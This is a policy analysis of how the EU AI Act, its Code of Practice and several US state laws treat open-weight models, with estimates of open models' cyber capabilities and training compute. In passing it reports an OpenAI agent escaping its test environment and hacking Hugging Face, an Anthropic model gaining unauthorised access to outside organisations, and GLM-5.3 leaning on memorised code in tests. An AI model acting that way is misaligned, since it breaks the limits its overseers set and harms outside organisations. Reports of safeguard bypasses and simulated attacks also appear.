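Suppose a company trains a closed model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It uses this model to generate a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes another 2 × 10^24. It then trains an open model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated text, which takes 6 × 10^24. The company must count only the last two figures toward the open model's total. That total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold of 10^25, even though the closed model that generated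 some of the training text used twelve times the threshold. If the company had made the generated text public, it would not have had to count the computation used to produce it. The Commission could still designate the open model as posing systemic risk, but it would have to identify the danger itself.

The Commission narrowed the exemption for companies with restrictive licences, confirmed it for companies that sell optional services, and made it easier for distilled models to stay exempt.

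### The Code of Practice and open models with systemic risk

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers of exempt open models do not need to follow the transparency chapter. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains few concessions for developers of open models.

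Signatories must test such a model, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report their reasoning to the AI Office. Their safeguards must be robust enough for the way they plan to release the model, including against attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. This requirement is much harder for open developers to meet, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. The main concession is that signatories have to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them.

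Monitoring is the other difficulty. Chae and colleagues note that open developers, unlike closed ones, often have no practical way to detect misuse or respond to it. The Code leaves signatories some choice of methods, so an open developer can collect incident reports, pay people who find flaws, and watch public forums and software repositories. But it may never learn of misuse by someone who keeps quiet about it. In practice, this makes monitoring a control-based duty, even though the Act treats open and closed models with systemic risk alike. An open developer should do more testing before release than a closed one because it will learn less afterwards.

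Mistral signed the Code, as did Google and OpenAI, which publish some open-weight models alongside closed ones. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

Meta was free to refuse to sign the Code, but developers who don't sign must explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It also promises to consider signatories' commitments when it sets fines.

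### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures such as recalls, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also fine a company for refusing a request for information. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

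The staff is small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible had 36 people just before the powers began. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times article that put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people in late September.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which covered safety, security and copyright. The unit has roughly the same number of staff.

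The Commission has not published the full list of recipients. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With so many recipients, the list probably includes companies that publish open-weight models, but no public inquiry had focused on such a model by early December 2026.

Some of the questions concern duties that still apply to exempt open developers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes a separate set of requests on copyright and transparency. These were aimed especially at companies that had avoided voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training content.

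The safety inquiry concerns closed companies. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked them for more information in November, including how they had changed their security practices.

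It is doubtful whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. The answer matters even more for open-weight models. If the AI Office must wait until a model is on the market, it can still order a closed developer to add safeguards, but an open developer can no longer change the copies people have downloaded.

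No public decision has yet applied the systemic-risk limit to an open model, so the enforcement record provides no evidence either way on whether the exemption is entrenched.

### The AI Omnibus left the exemption in place

Legislators could have used the July 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, to withdraw the exemption. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), they mainly postponed the high-risk rules and added new bans. The new bans slightly narrowed the exemption for AI systems, but the one for general-purpose models continued. In November 2026, *Studying AI Act Mentions* still described the exemption as in force.

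The exemption's survival is weak evidence of entrenchment, because the Commission's main critics asked for other things. According to Uuk's October newsletter, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement was below the level he wanted, and other members proposed liability rules. In November, civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to enforce the existing rules in full and to check developers' claims about training compute and test results.

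These critics probably saw little reason to attack the exemption, because it doesn't cover models with systemic risk and because the incidents that alarmed them involved companies with closed models. It is less likely that they had accepted the exemption as permanent.

### How publishers use the exemption

Nobody has counted the developers who rely on the exemption, but *Studying AI Act Mentions* comes closest. It searched for references to the Act in the description pages, discussions and change logs of all public models, datasets and demonstration apps created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. Two people independently classified every match and agreed in 96 per cent of cases.

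Of more than 4.2 million description pages, only 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,129 briefly stated that the publisher complied or that somebody else was responsible for compliance. Only nine argued that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. The study gives several of their reasons, such as that the model was not general-purpose, but the open-source exemption is not among them. One publisher mistook the Commission's guideline of 10^23 operations for a threshold in the Act.

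Some publishers who don't mention the Act may wrongly believe that they are exempt. Only 37.8 per cent of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form, according to earlier research that the study cites. But most of the three million models on the site are probably too small to be general-purpose, or are lightly modified versions of other people's models. Their publishers have no duties as providers of general-purpose models, so they don't need an exemption and have no reason to mention the Act. The study also covers only English text, and large companies may publish their compliance documents elsewhere.

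According to one discussion, the developer of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two open image generators, announced that it had retired them, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that these requirements can affect which open models developers continue to support.

In January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. They found that 99.6 per cent had a model card and 75.2 per cent had some safety information. Much of this information was vague, such as a warning that the model might produce harmful content, without an explanation of how anyone had tested it. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

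The figures on licences give a rough estimate of how many of these models could claim the exemption. About 61 per cent had permissive licences, most of which would satisfy the Commission. Another 15 per cent declared no licence, so they could not qualify. About 21 per cent had rules on acceptable use, and whether they qualify depends on how the Commission judges each restriction. The remaining few had partly restrictive licences. The exemption therefore seems to be available to well over half of the most popular models, although some of them are too small to need it.

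### Avoiding duties through nominal openness

The guidelines address much of the complaint in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the Act's loose definition invites "open-washing". A company can no longer expect an exemption if it caps the number of users, limits the model to research, charges businesses or offers the model only on its own paid platform.

The guidelines leave other ways to avoid duties. A company can publish the weights under a permissive licence, withhold its training data and test results, and sell a better version of the same model. It can also appear to restrict use more than it does. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models mostly under the permissive Apache licence, but has a separate usage policy that the model cards and licences do not mention. Chae and colleagues doubt that such policies are enforceable, because the licence already grants broad rights without those limits. Since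 the Commission judges the licence, Alibaba could probably claim the exemption for smaller Qwen models while its usage policy restrained hardly anyone.

A developer can also avoid the EU rules by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company outside the EU still builds the model into a product sold in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. It is less clear how this would work for a model that anyone in Europe can download.

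The most serious remaining gap concerns foreign developers whose models fall just below the systemic-risk threshold. They can calculate their own training compute, leave out the compute used to train any larger model they distilled, and conclude that the exemption applies. They then don't have to prepare a technical file for the AI Office or appoint a representative in the EU. If the AI Office doubted the calculation, it would have to pursue a company with no office or representative in Europe, and the weights would already be public.

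## State laws after SB 1047, 2025 to 2026

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed another AI safety bill by Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and in December 2026 Massachusetts legislators were still negotiating a stricter text. The California and New York laws and the text the Massachusetts Senate passed have no exemption for open models, but they also leave out most of the duties that open developers had said they could not carry out.

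### California's SB 53

SB 53 started as a much smaller bill. It dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate approved it 37 to 0, according to Bennett's (2025) committee staff analysis, *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*. In July 2025 Wiener added safety duties for large developers, and that version was already called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom had commissioned a report from a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency encouraged Wiener to proceed. The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

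The law covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Wiener dropped the parts of SB 1047 that had worried open developers most. SB 53 has no category of derivative models, no ban on releasing a dangerous model, and no shutdown requirement. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 also leaves out the yearly outside audit.

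Every year, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the requirement to consider input from "academics, industry, the open-source community" and others. SB 1047 would have given the open-source community a larger role, with a seat on a regulatory board.

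The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General make rules, while the final law has the department make recommendations instead. This change probably matters more to open developers than the consultation does. If models trained with less than 10^26 operations become dangerous, the department can recommend a lower threshold, but legislators have to pass it.

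Economic Security California Action and Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and also sponsored SB 53. They had asked for a ban on dangerous releases in 2024 and accepted a bill without one in 2025. When advocates ask for less, that is one sign of entrenchment, but Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047 without mentioning open source, and the two groups may have asked only for what he would sign.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face.

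### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a scope close to SB 1047's. The Act applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, which were generally models that needed more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. The June text also covered some models distilled from a frontier model.

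The first version of the Act would have barred developers from releasing any frontier model whose release posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Like SB 1047's release ban, this one would have been harder to satisfy with an open model than with a closed one. The article reports that universities helped oppose the bill. Many of them belonged to the AI Alliance, a group founded by Meta and IBM that promotes open AI development.

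Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 and that it closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier article with a text that has no release ban, shutdown duty or mention of distillation.

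The amended Act defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". People who download weights can do all of these things, so a company that publishes weights must issue the same reports as one that sells access. The definition excludes models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation. A company could try to use this exception by calling a public release a "research preview", but the argument would be weak if anyone could use the model for anything.

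The Act's express exemptions cover both academic research at accredited New York universities and Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. They depend on who the developer is and don't mention openness.

Several duties shrink once a developer publishes the weights:

- The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased" weights, so nothing remains to protect after publication.
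- Unauthorised access to the weights, or unauthorised modification, counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. An open licence authorises both.
- A developer must report an incident within 72 hours, but the clock starts only when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. An open developer may never learn.
- A large developer can argue that another person was responsible for the harm.

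These are control-based elements in a law that otherwise treats open and closed models alike. One requirement could be harder on open developers. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement, renewed every two years, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and it must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. A closed developer can stop serving the state, but an open model will keep running there, and it is unclear from the text whether its developer is still "deploying" it years after publication.

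Another clause of the Act excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by pointing out that last year's open model already gives the same instructions. This partly prevents the problem with marginal risk, where each release raises the baseline for the next, but the clause covers only information and not, for example, a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack by itself.

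### A published model under the New York Act

The San Diego company in the earlier example trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million and publishes the weights. If people in New York use the model and the company has more than $500 million in revenue, it must publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessments. The Act doesn't specify that the company must test what the model can do after somebody retrains it. SB 1047 did specify this test, which is the most important one for an open model.

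Suppose the company runs the test anyway and finds that $2,000 of retraining would let the model help with a biological weapon. SB 1047 would probably have prohibited publication. New York's Act prohibits it only if the company's own framework rules it out, so a company that never promised to withhold such a model might not break the law by releasing it. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million for a first violation (0.5 per cent of this model's training cost) and $3 million for later ones. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation that led to deaths was 10 per cent of the cost of computing power, or about $20 million.

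A company with less revenue only has to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, report incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even these duties have little force, because the civil penalty clause names only large developers. A small laboratory with a very large model benefits equally whether it publishes the model or keeps it closed.

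The stranger who retrains the model for $2,000 has no duties, just as under SB 1047. But SB 1047 would have made the corporation that spends $40 million and 4 × 10^25 operations on retraining the developer of a new covered model. New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so its law does not cover the corporation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also concludes that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

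### Illinois and other states

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the House passed the bill unanimously, and it was the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that legislators otherwise largely modelled it on the California and New York laws, and that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions in all three laws, so publishing weights probably counts as deployment in Illinois too.

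A high threshold can also work against open developers. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield the developers of frontier models from some liability for mass-casualty harms. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute. The developer of a smaller open model would have no duties under SB 315 but would not get SB 3444's liability shield either.

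Michigan also has a frontier AI bill, HB 4668. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with the California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts texts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

### The Massachusetts bills

Senator Barry Finegold filed Massachusetts's original bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, in January 2025. According to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, its penalties ranged from 5 to 15 per cent of a model's training costs. These penalties were much closer to SB 1047's than to SB 53's. In October 2025, weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, a redraft replaced the bill and took the same title as California's law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

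The Massachusetts Senate added a longer version to an economic development bill in July 2026. The text defines "deploy" in the same words as New York's and uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It treats open and closed models alike and repeats California's instruction to consult "the open-source community" about future definitions.

The Senate's main additions are two recurring assessments. A large developer must publish a report on the catastrophic risks of the models it deploys and update it at least every 180 days. It must also pay independent experts to evaluate its frontier models at least every 120 days, and the experts must publish their findings. The state could not use those findings to halt AI development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

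These duties would be unusual for open developers because they continue after release but do not require control over the model. A developer that has published its weights can still let experts test them again, for example when somebody invents a better way to remove safeguards. The burden might last longer for an open developer than for a closed company, which can retire a model. A developer must also keep each audit report "for the duration of the frontier model's deployment plus 5 years", and nobody can say when the deployment of a downloadable model ends.

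The text is stricter about leaks than New York's. A developer must report unauthorised access to its weights or their "inadvertent release" within 15 days, even if nobody is hurt. Deliberate publication is not an incident, so a company must file a report if its weights leak but not if it publishes them.

Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of the Massachusetts proposal. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic endorsed one that required independent tests every six months and public reports on the results, and let the Attorney General enforce it through lawsuits and civil penalties. Some weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. The Senate's text requires evaluations every 120 days, so Anthropic may have first endorsed an earlier draft, but it later called the proposal the strongest AI legislation in the country.

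Axios does not report how OpenAI's preferred version treated open weights. OpenAI told Ryan that it wanted a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law, and a bill like that would probably treat open and closed releases alike. The companies' dispute in Massachusetts was over reviews of models, not openness. OpenAI argued that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the very risks legislators were worried about. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart.

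Neither version had become law by early December 2026. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House had passed its own economic development bill 148 to 2 without any frontier AI provisions. A House committee had dropped the safety language, according to the trade publication Agency Checklists (2026). Six negotiators from the two chambers, including Finegold, have been working on a compromise since 30 July. The bill will fail if the chambers do not pass a compromise by 5 January 2027.

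### Exemption wording in California's age-check law

The clearest recent open-source exemption in state law concerns operating systems. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043 of 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date when an account is set up, and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to an operating system or app.

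As Slater explains, legislators dealt with the two problems separately in AB 1856, the 2026 amending bill. They limited the law to stand-alone consumer products, which relieves people who contribute components. They also added an express licence-based exemption for anyone who distributes an operating system or app under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it.

AB 1043 is law. Slater, writing on 11 September 2026, describes AB 1856 as a revised bill and doesn't report that the governor has signed it. He reports that Colorado took a similar approach in its own age-check legislation, but he doesn't say that it copied California. The same campaign may have produced both changes. System76, a Linux computer maker and one of the objectors he links to, wrote about the exemptions in both states together.

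The age-check exemption is good evidence that exemption wording can spread quickly among legislators who face the same complaint, but it would be a poor model for an AI law. A Linux project without user accounts can't collect birth dates, but a company that has trained a frontier model can test it for dangerous capabilities whatever licence it chooses. The exemption also has no upper limit of the kind in the EU AI Act, so the same wording in an AI law would cover even the most capable model if its licence were permissive enough.

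A test based on the licence would also depend on a document with uncertain legal effect. Open-source licences are copyright licences, and Chae and colleagues point out that model weights may not be copyrightable, because copyright requires a human author.

### Whether duties should follow knowledge and control

Slater objects that legislators tend to imagine one company that makes a product, controls its distribution and supervises its use. He wants each actor's duties to match what it knows and can control. He adds that open developers can test and document their systems like anyone else. He also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself.

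However, Slater's principle can leave nobody responsible for a model once its weights are published. The developer can no longer prevent misuse (a point Axios attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei), so under the principle it has no duty to do so. Under New York's Act, the website that hosts the model and the firm that retrains it generally have no duties either, which leaves only the user, who may be the attacker.

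The original developer can try to bind users by contract, but Chae and colleagues note that US courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

Criminal law still applies to the attacker, and New York's Act leaves other legal duties in place, so victims could sue the developer for negligence. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that nobody is responsible. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they do little to deter a developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

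A duty to test before release would answer part of the objection, and Slater's own principle supports such a duty. The public would also learn from the evaluations in the Massachusetts Senate's text whether a published model had become more dangerous than its developer expected. Nobody could withdraw the model, but governments and companies could prepare for its misuse.

### Copying and caution in the state texts

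| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | How it treats open models | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | No exemption; covers models above 10^26 operations | Equal treatment above the threshold, exclusion by definition below it |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Replaced in March 2026 | No release if it creates "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Equal treatment above the threshold, exclusion by definition for most models below it |
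| New York RAISE Act, amended | Signed 27 March 2026 | Offering a model for "modification" or "copying" is deployment; only "unreleased" weights need protection | Equal treatment above the threshold, with some control-based duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Definitions nearly identical to California's and New York's | Probably the same as California |
| Massachusetts Senate text | In negotiation until 5 January 2027 | Same definition of deployment; outside evaluation every 120 days | Equal treatment above the threshold, with duties that continue after release |
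| Massachusetts House text | In negotiation until 5 January 2027 | No frontier AI provisions | None |
| California AB 1043, with AB 1856 (not AI laws) | AB 1043 enacted in 2025; AB 1856 revised in 2026 | Excludes software that recipients may "copy, redistribute, and modify" | Express exemption |
| Colorado age-check legislation (not an AI law) | Similar approach adopted | Similar exclusion | Express exemption |

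States have copied one another's AI laws, but they have not copied an open-source exemption. Most open models fall outside these laws, at least for now, because they are below the threshold of 10^26 operations, which was already in SB 1047. Open developers above the threshold benefit mainly because legislators left some duties out of the laws.

Caution probably explains most of the omissions. Wiener wrote SB 53 after a veto and an expert report that favoured transparency, and Hochul insisted on changes to a bill that had already passed. Open developers wanted these changes, but so did others. OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, had opposed SB 1047 and later encouraged states to adopt similar laws, a strategy that Lehane (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

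By the signs of entrenchment set out earlier, new laws that treat open and closed models alike are evidence that the exemption is not entrenched. The absence of a release ban is harder to interpret, because legislators may have decided that such bans are unwise or only that they are too difficult to pass. California's governor vetoed one, New York removed another, and even the Massachusetts senators, who went furthest, did not let the state stop a release.

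The shared threshold could last longer than any exemption. Once several states use the same definition, companies can object when another state departs from it, as OpenAI did when Fowler, objecting to additional reviews, told Ryan that inconsistency "just means confusion". A state that lowered the threshold to reach smaller open models would face the same complaint, also from open developers. The Massachusetts senators left the threshold at 10^26.

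## Open-weight capabilities measured against the legal thresholds, 2025 to 2026

The EU's systemic-risk category starts at 10^25 training operations, and the state safety laws start at 10^26. These thresholds work only if dangerous models exceed them. By late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, and one open-weight model had completed an attack on a simulated company network without human help. Yet DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the leading open models of their time, were below both thresholds.

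### The lag behind closed models

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. On cybersecurity, Lee and Barry of the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the strongest open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months.

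Researchers usually calculate an open model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose scores Raschka also used. It matches GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and puts the lag at 3.4 months. The longest lag it found was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

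The two headline figures differ partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, two or three months shorter than its cybersecurity figure. The headline figures also concern different models. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without cyber-related data, so it can be the best open model overall without being the best at hacking.

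The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, and if open developers do this more than closed developers, public benchmarks understate the lag.

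A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking tasks by how long a human would need for them. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months. If that length doubles every *D* months, a model that is *L* months behind can complete tasks only

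2^(−*L*/*D*)

times as long as the leader can. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind, so they could complete tasks about half as long. At the same rate of doubling, a three-month lag gives 69 per cent and a seven-month lag 43 per cent.

### Government tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost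 seven months older. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because they came from only a few networks. It also warned that the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and combined results from many tests to estimate its abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. Epoch AI instead found that open models were further behind in hacking than in general ability. The difference between the two lags is therefore too uncertain to base a rule on.

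In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it initial access. On 41 tasks that tested building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

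GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would delay publishing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits commercially if people distrust open models.

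Other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code it remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined,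 and Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too. GLM-5.3's score may therefore overstate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

### Models that may have reached a danger threshold

Some developers set their own dangerous-capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for any model that may have reached one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* classified a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. Four months later, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched that model on AISI's short tasks. So on at least one set of tests, an open-weight model has reached a level at which a leading developer wanted stronger safeguards.

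In biology, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, which concerns help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. If open models are also three to seven months behind in biology, one could match Opus 5.5 between December 2026 and April 2027.

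That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic first applied its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The best open models have since overtaken Opus 4 in general ability, so they may already have reached the lower threshold. But general ability is a poor guide to biological ability, and developers can leave biological data out of training. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

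Reaching a precautionary threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous. In a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks (Hong et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). This is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but today's best open models have overtaken those. The trial shows much less about people with scientific training.

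### The compute of leading open models

None of these test results automatically brings a model under the EU's systemic-risk duties or the state laws, because both rely mainly on training compute. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the usual rule of thumb becomes

*C* ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Published | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (states)? |
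|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B to train, yet DeepSeek reported that its model did better on most benchmarks. Of the two, EU law presumes that only the older model, Llama, poses systemic risk.

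The estimates cover only the main training run, but the EU also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. For Kimi K2, these would have had to take more than twice as much compute as the main run to bring the total above 10^25.

Kimi K3 is closer to the EU threshold and may well be above it. It has 2.8 trillion total parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If the share active for each token is the same as in Kimi K2, about 3.2 per cent, roughly 90 billion are active. The model would then cross the EU threshold of 10^25 after training on 18.5 trillion tokens, about a fifth more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. It would need 185 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, so the state laws are very unlikely to cover it.

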